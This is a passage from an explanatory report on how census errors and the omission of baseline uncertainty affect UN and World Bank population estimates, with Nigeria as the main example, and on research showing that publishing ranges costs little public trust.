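The two kinds of error are hard to separate where few births are registered, because demographers there also use the census to estimate fertility. In a method called reverse survival, they work back from the children alive in a census to the number of births. Suppose a census finds 700 children under five for every 1,000 women aged 15 to 49, and one in ten of the children born in those five years has died. There were then 700 ÷ 0.9 = 778 births over the five years, or 0.156 per woman per year. Over 35 childbearing years, this makes about 5.4 births per woman.

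If officials added 10 per cent to every age group, the result is still 5.4, because the extra women offset the extra children. If they added 10 per cent to the children only, the result is 6.0. The error therefore depends on who the invented people are as well as how many there are. If the extra names on Nigeria's 2006 census forms were mostly children, they could have raised the fertility estimate as well as the total. The UN Population Division weighs such estimates against surveys, which limits the error, but for some countries it also adjusts fertility to fit the size of age groups in successive censuses.

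School enrolments can cause the same problem. Gerland explained in the Scientific American article that the UN had to rely on education statistics under China's one-child policy because parents hid births. That was reasonable, but padded school rolls like those in Jieshou would make the estimated number of births too high. In 2011 the demographer Sergei Scherbov told the BBC that Chinese fertility was about 1.4 children per woman, while the UN had used 1.7 for 2000 to 2005. He thought the UN might have overestimated China's population by several million.

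Where officials register nearly all births but overstate the population, the calculated fertility rate is too low. The UN's model then places the country further along in its fertility decline than it is.

### What the UN's intervals leave out

The UN Population Division states in its methodology report that its probabilistic projections "do not consider the uncertainty in the baseline population". Their prediction intervals also leave out uncertainty about current death and migration rates.

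The omission matters most in the near term. Zeifman, Hertog and colleagues, demographers at the Division, gave 95 per cent intervals from the 2022 edition for 2037 and 2058. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so one can add to these intervals a baseline error of 2 per cent either way, treated here as a 95 per cent range.

| | UN interval (billions) | Half-width | With baseline error |
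|---|---|---|---|
| 2037 | 8.8 to 9.1 | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| 2058 | 9.5 to 10.5 | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| 2100 | 8.9 to 12.4 | 17% | 17% |

Including baseline error would make the range for 2037 about 50% wider but would hardly change the range for 2100. Leaving it out is therefore a minor flaw when projecting the world's population around the peak, though it could be a serious one for a single country with a poor census.

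Ignoring errors in past data has made the UN's projection intervals too narrow before. Liu and Raftery fitted the older UN fertility model to data up to 2005 and projected fertility over the next ten years for 201 countries and areas. The model's 95 per cent intervals contained the later estimate only 86.7 per cent of the time. When they allowed for errors in past fertility data, the share rose to 94.5 per cent. The average error of the central forecasts barely changed, falling from 0.250 to 0.242 births per woman.

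Past estimates of Nigeria's fertility have had large errors. Direct estimates from the Demographic and Health Surveys, the best source, had a typical error of 0.4 births per woman, and indirect estimates from malaria surveys had a typical error of 1.3.

### Reconstructing past populations with their errors

Bayesian reconstruction does for the whole population what Liu and Raftery did for fertility. In *Reconstructing Past Populations With Uncertainty From Fragmentary Data*, Wheldon, Raftery and colleagues (2013) developed the method for women only. One co-author, Gerland, led the work on the UN's 2024 edition.

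The demographers begin with a best estimate of the starting population, birth rates, survival and migration, after correcting for known biases. They estimate the error in each, often by asking experts for a range that should have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. A computer then projects a very large number of combinations of these values forward with the cohort-component method and gives more weight to those that end up near the later census counts. The counts also have errors, so a combination need not match them exactly.

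Suppose demographers know a country's starting population exactly, and adding births, deaths and migration gives a current population of 10.2 million, with a standard error of 0.3 million. A census finds 10.0 million, with a standard error of 0.2 million. Weighting each figure by one over its squared standard error gives 10.06 million, with a standard error of 0.17 million, so the demographers' original estimate falls by 0.14 million. If migration accounts for 78 per cent of the squared standard error in that estimate, 78 per cent of the correction goes to migration and the rest to births and deaths. The UN's analysts, by contrast, often assign the whole gap between the estimate and the census to migration.

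Wheldon and colleagues applied the method to Burkina Faso, whose female population grew from 2.3 to 6.9 million between 1960 and 2005. The 95 per cent interval for each age group in 1960 extended at most 7.4 per cent either side of the central estimate, and the interval for fertility extended about half a child either side. Migration was much less certain, with an interval for 1995 to 2000 that ran from a net loss of 73,000 women a year to a net gain of 11,000, although demographers usually describe Burkina Faso as a country of emigration. When the team left out one census at a time and estimated it from the others, the predicted age-group counts were off by 3.9 per cent on average.

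*Bayesian population reconstruction of female populations* (Wheldon, Raftery and colleagues, 2016) tests the method on countries with better and worse data. Laos had no post-enumeration survey and no direct data on adult deaths, so UN analysts assumed errors of 10 per cent in the counts. For New Zealand, the team assumed 2.5 per cent. In Sri Lanka, surveys and other records implied about 5.0 births per woman in the early 1950s, but the later censuses contained too many children for that rate, and the reconstruction put fertility between 5.1 and 5.7. *Bayesian Reconstruction of Two-Sex Populations by Age* (2013) extends the method to men.

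The UN could use such results by starting each of its 2,000 simulated futures from a different reconstructed population. The intervals would then include the part of the baseline error that the method can detect.

The method cannot detect systematic bias, so analysts have to remove it before they start. Like demographic analysis, the method would miss an inflation of the same size in every census, and the interval would be centered on the wrong number. It also provides almost no information about the years after the last census. For Nigeria, a reconstruction would rest on real counts only up to 2006, and the width of the interval for 2024 would depend mostly on the errors that experts assumed.

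## How the uncertainty should be reported

The UN Population Division publishes 80 and 95 per cent prediction intervals on its website and, in the preface to its methodology report, encourages readers to look at them as well as the medium scenario. The intervals rarely reach the public because databases and news reports mostly give only the medium scenario.

### What readers see now

The World Bank's databases show how the intervals get dropped. Suzuki, Serajuddin and Mahler (2024), in *Population Estimates and Projections for the World Bank*, explain that the Bank uses national figures for about a third of economies and the UN's for the rest. For future years it copies the UN's medium scenario. Even when the Bank starts from a national figure, it applies the UN's assumptions about births, deaths and migration, so agreement between the Bank's projections and the UN's is no evidence that either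 is right.

The World Bank's main database contains only estimates, except that the Bank uses the UN's medium scenario for the latest year when the UN has no estimate for it yet. A user who downloads that figure gets a projection without being warned. The Bank also divides national income by population and uses the result in setting its lending terms. If a country has 10 per cent fewer people than its official figure, its income per head is about 11 per cent higher than the Bank's figure.

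The Bank's figure for Nigeria in 2024 is 232,679,478. Nigeria grows by roughly 5 million people a year, or one every six seconds, so the last digit of even a perfect count would soon be out of date. The Bank gives no range for the figure and does not note beside it that the last census was in 2006.

News reports treat other statistics the same way. "Estimated numbers with major uncertainties get reported as absolutes," the psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles says in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*.

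Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls exact figures that rest on limited data and unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude". Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, blames incentives, since scientists reward strong findings and the public wants simple answers. The National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, report Manski's further guess that analysts at the US Congressional Budget Office know their estimates need ranges but may think members of Congress cannot cope with them.

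### What to publish beside each figure

The most useful change would be to give ranges for present populations as well as future ones. Readers already expect the future to be uncertain. In a British experiment, one group read a projection of COVID-19 deaths and another read an estimate of current deaths. Neither text mentioned uncertainty, but the first group thought its figure was less certain. Readers therefore need more help seeing the uncertainty in today's population than in the total for 2100, but they currently get less.

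Under the GATHER guidelines, a checklist for global health estimates that experts convened by the World Health Organization published in 2016, researchers should report a measure of uncertainty with their estimates and state which sources of uncertainty they included and which they left out. The UN's demographers disclose in their methodology report that their intervals leave out baseline error, but few readers of a headline will look there.

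Some forecasters and national offices already publish ranges for their estimates of current figures. IHME gave one for world population in 2017. Britain's Office for National Statistics gave its 2011 census estimate for England and Wales a margin of about 0.15 per cent either way, and it publishes intervals for other statistics even when they are wide. In early 2019 it estimated that unemployment had fallen by 119,000 over a year, give or take 96,000.

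The U.S. Census Bureau slightly alters its published tables to protect people's privacy. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (2023) asks it to publish margins of error for these tables, or at least the average error for places of each size. The Bureau has never published such figures for the method it used from 1990 to 2010, which swapped some records between areas. Precise error figures for very small places could weaken the privacy protection, so the Bureau would have to weigh the benefit of publishing them against that risk.

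Each country's figure should also come with the date of its last census and a grade for data quality. The World Bank already has most of a grading system. It accepts a national figure only if the country passes three tests. Officials must register at least 90 per cent of births and deaths or have another reliable source. They must update the population with records of births, deaths and migration or take it from a register. The last census must be no more than 15 years old, unless a register replaces it. The Bank uses these tests only to choose between sources, but it could publish the results. Nigeria fails the tests on births and census date.

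A padded census can pass the tests. Pakistan's 2023 census is recent enough, although officials threw out millions of the people it had recorded in Balochistan. A grade should therefore also depend on whether anyone checked the count independently and looked for invented people as well as missed ones.

Figures should be rounded according to the size of their error. A figure that could be off by 10 million should be rounded to the nearest 10 million, so Nigeria's population would be given as "about 230 million". For Denmark, which keeps a register of all its residents, rounding to the nearest 10,000 would be reasonable. The data files should keep the unrounded figures. If the UN rounded the populations of all 237 countries and areas to the nearest million before adding them up, the world total would typically be off by about 4 million, and every country with fewer than half a million people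 would be recorded as having no people.

The UN could easily publish a probability distribution for the peak year, because it already has 2,000 simulated futures and need only count how many peak in each year. In this table, the last row is based on the UN's estimate of an 80 per cent chance of a peak before 2100, and the other rows are invented.

| World population peaks | Simulated futures | Probability |
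|---|---|---|
| before 2070 | 200 | 10% |
| 2070 to 2084 | 600 | 30% |
| 2085 to 2099 | 800 | 40% |
| not before 2100 | 400 | 20% |

With these numbers, half of the futures would peak by about 2088, four years after the peak in the medium scenario. No single year is likely, and the curve is so flat at the top that it makes more sense to report the peak in bands of five years or more than in individual years.

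Scenarios belong in a separate chart from the intervals, because they show the effects of particular assumptions rather than the range of likely outcomes. The 2024 edition has thirteen scenarios. In one, no girl under 18 has a baby, and the population of sub-Saharan Africa in 2054 is 3.8 per cent smaller than in the medium scenario. Nobody expects that to happen, and the scenario is meant only to show how much early births add to growth. For the same reason, a chart should not shade the area between the high and low scenarios as if it were an interval.

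### Bounds instead of a single number

A statistical interval needs a model of the errors, and for a disputed census nobody has a good one. Manski's field, partial identification, is the study of what data can establish when they are not enough to determine a single number. The researcher states a range for each assumption and works out the lowest and highest answers compatible with those ranges, instead of choosing the most convenient assumptions.

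For a census, the calculation is short:

true population = census count × (1 − f) ÷ (1 − m)

Nigeria's 2006 census counted 140.4 million people. If up to 15 per cent of the entries were false and the census missed up to 10 per cent of the population, the true figure for 2006 was between 119 million (140.4 × 0.85) and 156 million (140.4 ÷ 0.9). Applying eighteen years of growth to both figures gives the bounds for 2024.

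| Assumed false entries | Assumed share missed | Assumed growth per year | Population in 2024 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15% | 0 to 10% | 2 to 3% | 170 to 266 |
| 0 to 15% | 0 to 10% | 2.5% | 186 to 243 |
| 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 219 |

The last row looks the most informative, but it is the easiest to dispute because it is right only if all three assumptions are. Manski argues that weak assumptions can win wide agreement, while strong ones provoke sharp disputes. Someone who thinks a quarter of the 2006 entries were false can change one number and recalculate the result.

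The method's weakness is that someone must still choose the limits, and wide limits can make the result useless. A range of 170 to 266 million, for example, is too wide for planning schools. But the method also shows which evidence would help most. Fixing the growth rate at a single value narrows the range by about 40 million, and better surveys of births could achieve much of that reduction without a census.

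Manski also criticises "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. The UN's projected peak in 2084 and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's in 2056 become a clear example when a newspaper prints only one of them. If it printed both, with the fertility each assumes, readers could at least see what the disagreement is about.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

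Many officials and journalists fear that reporting uncertainty reduces public trust in the numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group read only the central figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also read a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the central figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence.

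The later experiments varied the wording and the topic:

- Halving or doubling the width of the range made little difference to how uncertain people thought the number was.
- The word "estimated" had no effect. People who read it found the number no less certain than people who read the bare figure.
- A range after the central figure did not significantly reduce trust in the number. A range without a central figure did, and so did a plus-or-minus sign in one experiment, though not in another.
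- The fourth experiment used net migration from the EU, a contested subject in Britain. People hostile to immigration trusted the figure less to begin with, but the range affected them no differently from anyone else.

In the fifth experiment, the BBC showed readers different versions of a real article on unemployment in October 2019. One version gave the rate as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions afterwards, the range did not significantly change trust in the number or in the statisticians. These readers already trusted the statisticians a good deal, and the range was narrow.

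Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17 per cent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and one group also saw "range between 10% and 34%". That range is proportionally much wider than any serious range for Nigeria's population.

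The table shows the effects in standard deviations. An effect of −0.15 is about a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale.

| | Numerical range | Vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| van der Bles and colleagues, trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, trust in the number | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Kerr and colleagues, trust in the source | not significant | −0.09 |

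Kerr and colleagues then tested present and future figures on 2,309 people in Britain. Some read that about 555 people a day had died of COVID-19 in the past week (range 439 to 698), and others read that about 591 a day would die in the coming week (range 371 to 1,081). Giving the range did not lower trust in either figure, and people trusted the projection as much as the estimate. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

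Other research mostly agrees. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies found no effect. Most of the 28 studies used fictitious settings without real communicators. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, a margin of error made health information seem less trustworthy to Norwegians in one version of the text, while the effect on Americans was smaller and not significant. The same paper cites work in which labeling evidence as low quality also reduced trust. A population grade is meant to have that effect, since people should trust a figure from a 1984 census less than one from a good register.

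Disagreement between experts seems to damage credibility more than a range does. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which sources were seen as less credible when half the experts contradicted the other half than when all of them agreed that the matter was uncertain. A report on the peak would therefore do better to start with the range than with a dispute between the UN and its critics.

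False certainty can also damage trust later, when the evidence changes. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a made-up health authority's statement that a new vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation, a finding that later changed. Stating the uncertainty at the start protected the authority against a loss of trust. This is directly relevant to the UN, which has cut its projection for 2100 by a billion since 2017 and will certainly revise it again.

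None of these experiments used a population total, and none of the 12 countries was in Africa or South Asia, where the headcounts are most doubtful. The results are stronger evidence for publishing ranges in Britain or Mexico than in Nigeria, where many people already distrust the census.

### Seats, money and interested parties

The strongest practical objection to ranges is that some decisions, such as how many seats to give a state, require a single number, but governments can still publish the range beside it. In the United States, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), officials divide seats among the states, draw districts and update population estimates without allowing for uncertainty in the census. The law can fix in advance which figure counts, so that nobody chooses after seeing the results.

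For many other decisions, the range leads to a better choice than the single number. Suppose a health ministry is ordering one vaccine dose per person for a population of between 9 and 12 million. Each unused dose wastes $2, and each missing dose costs an extra $6 in an emergency order. If the ministry orders for the midpoint, 10.5 million, and the population is 12 million, the mistake costs $9 million. If it orders 11.25 million doses, the mistake costs at most $4.5 million, at either end of the range. Choosing the option whose worst mistake costs least, which economists call minimax regret, is one way to act on a range.

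Interested parties can also exploit a range. A governor whose state receives money by headcount will quote the upper end, and a rival will quote the lower. But states also promote favourable figures when no range is published, as Lagos did after the 2006 census. A published range would at least have limited that argument, because even the satellite-based interval for Lagos about ten years later ends well below the state's claim. The trust experiments do not answer this objection, because they tested readers, not politicians. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that people may accept uncertainty less readily when it surrounds evidence they agree with, although this pattern did not appear in the migration experiment.

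An interval can also falsely reassure people if it leaves out the largest error, as the very narrow one for Papua New Guinea seems to have done. Readers will not correct for this, since doubling the width of a range hardly changed how uncertain people thought a number was. GATHER's rule on stating omitted sources of error partly solves this if the statement appears next to the interval. Where the omitted error is large, as in any country without a recent census, it would be better to publish bounds like those for Nigeria, even though they are wider and depend on judgement.

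### Two figures rewritten

"World population will peak in 2086" was a fair summary of the medium scenario in 2022, but a poor summary of the projection. At the time the UN put the chance of any peak before 2100 at about 50 per cent, so the headline turned a coin toss into a fact. "Even odds that world population will peak this century" would have been accurate. With the 2024 figures, the headline and opening could be:

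> The UN estimates an 80 per cent chance that the world's population will peak this century, up from around 30 per cent ten years ago. Its central projection has the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, but the peak could come as early as the mid-2060s. The projection assumes that today's estimate of 8.2 billion is correct.

The headline gives a number instead of "probably" because, according to *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, people sometimes think less of advisers who use that word. The figure from ten years ago shows readers that the projection may change again.

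For a single country, the range has to come from outside the UN's database, which gives none for the present. "Nigeria has 232,679,478 people" could become:

> The UN estimates that Nigeria had about 230 million people in 2024, but the true number could be anywhere from 190 to 250 million. The data quality is low because the last census was in 2006 and politicians still dispute its results.

The range is the satellite and survey estimate for 2017, carried forward at the UN's growth rate and rounded. It is not a 95 per cent interval, because the growth rate is also uncertain, and the wording "could be anywhere from" avoids implying that it is. The sentence about the census gives the reason for the uncertainty, because a range alone may not be enough. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* notes that ranges on their own can worry people and reduce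 their understanding, and in its trial the researchers gave the reason for the uncertainty along with the range.
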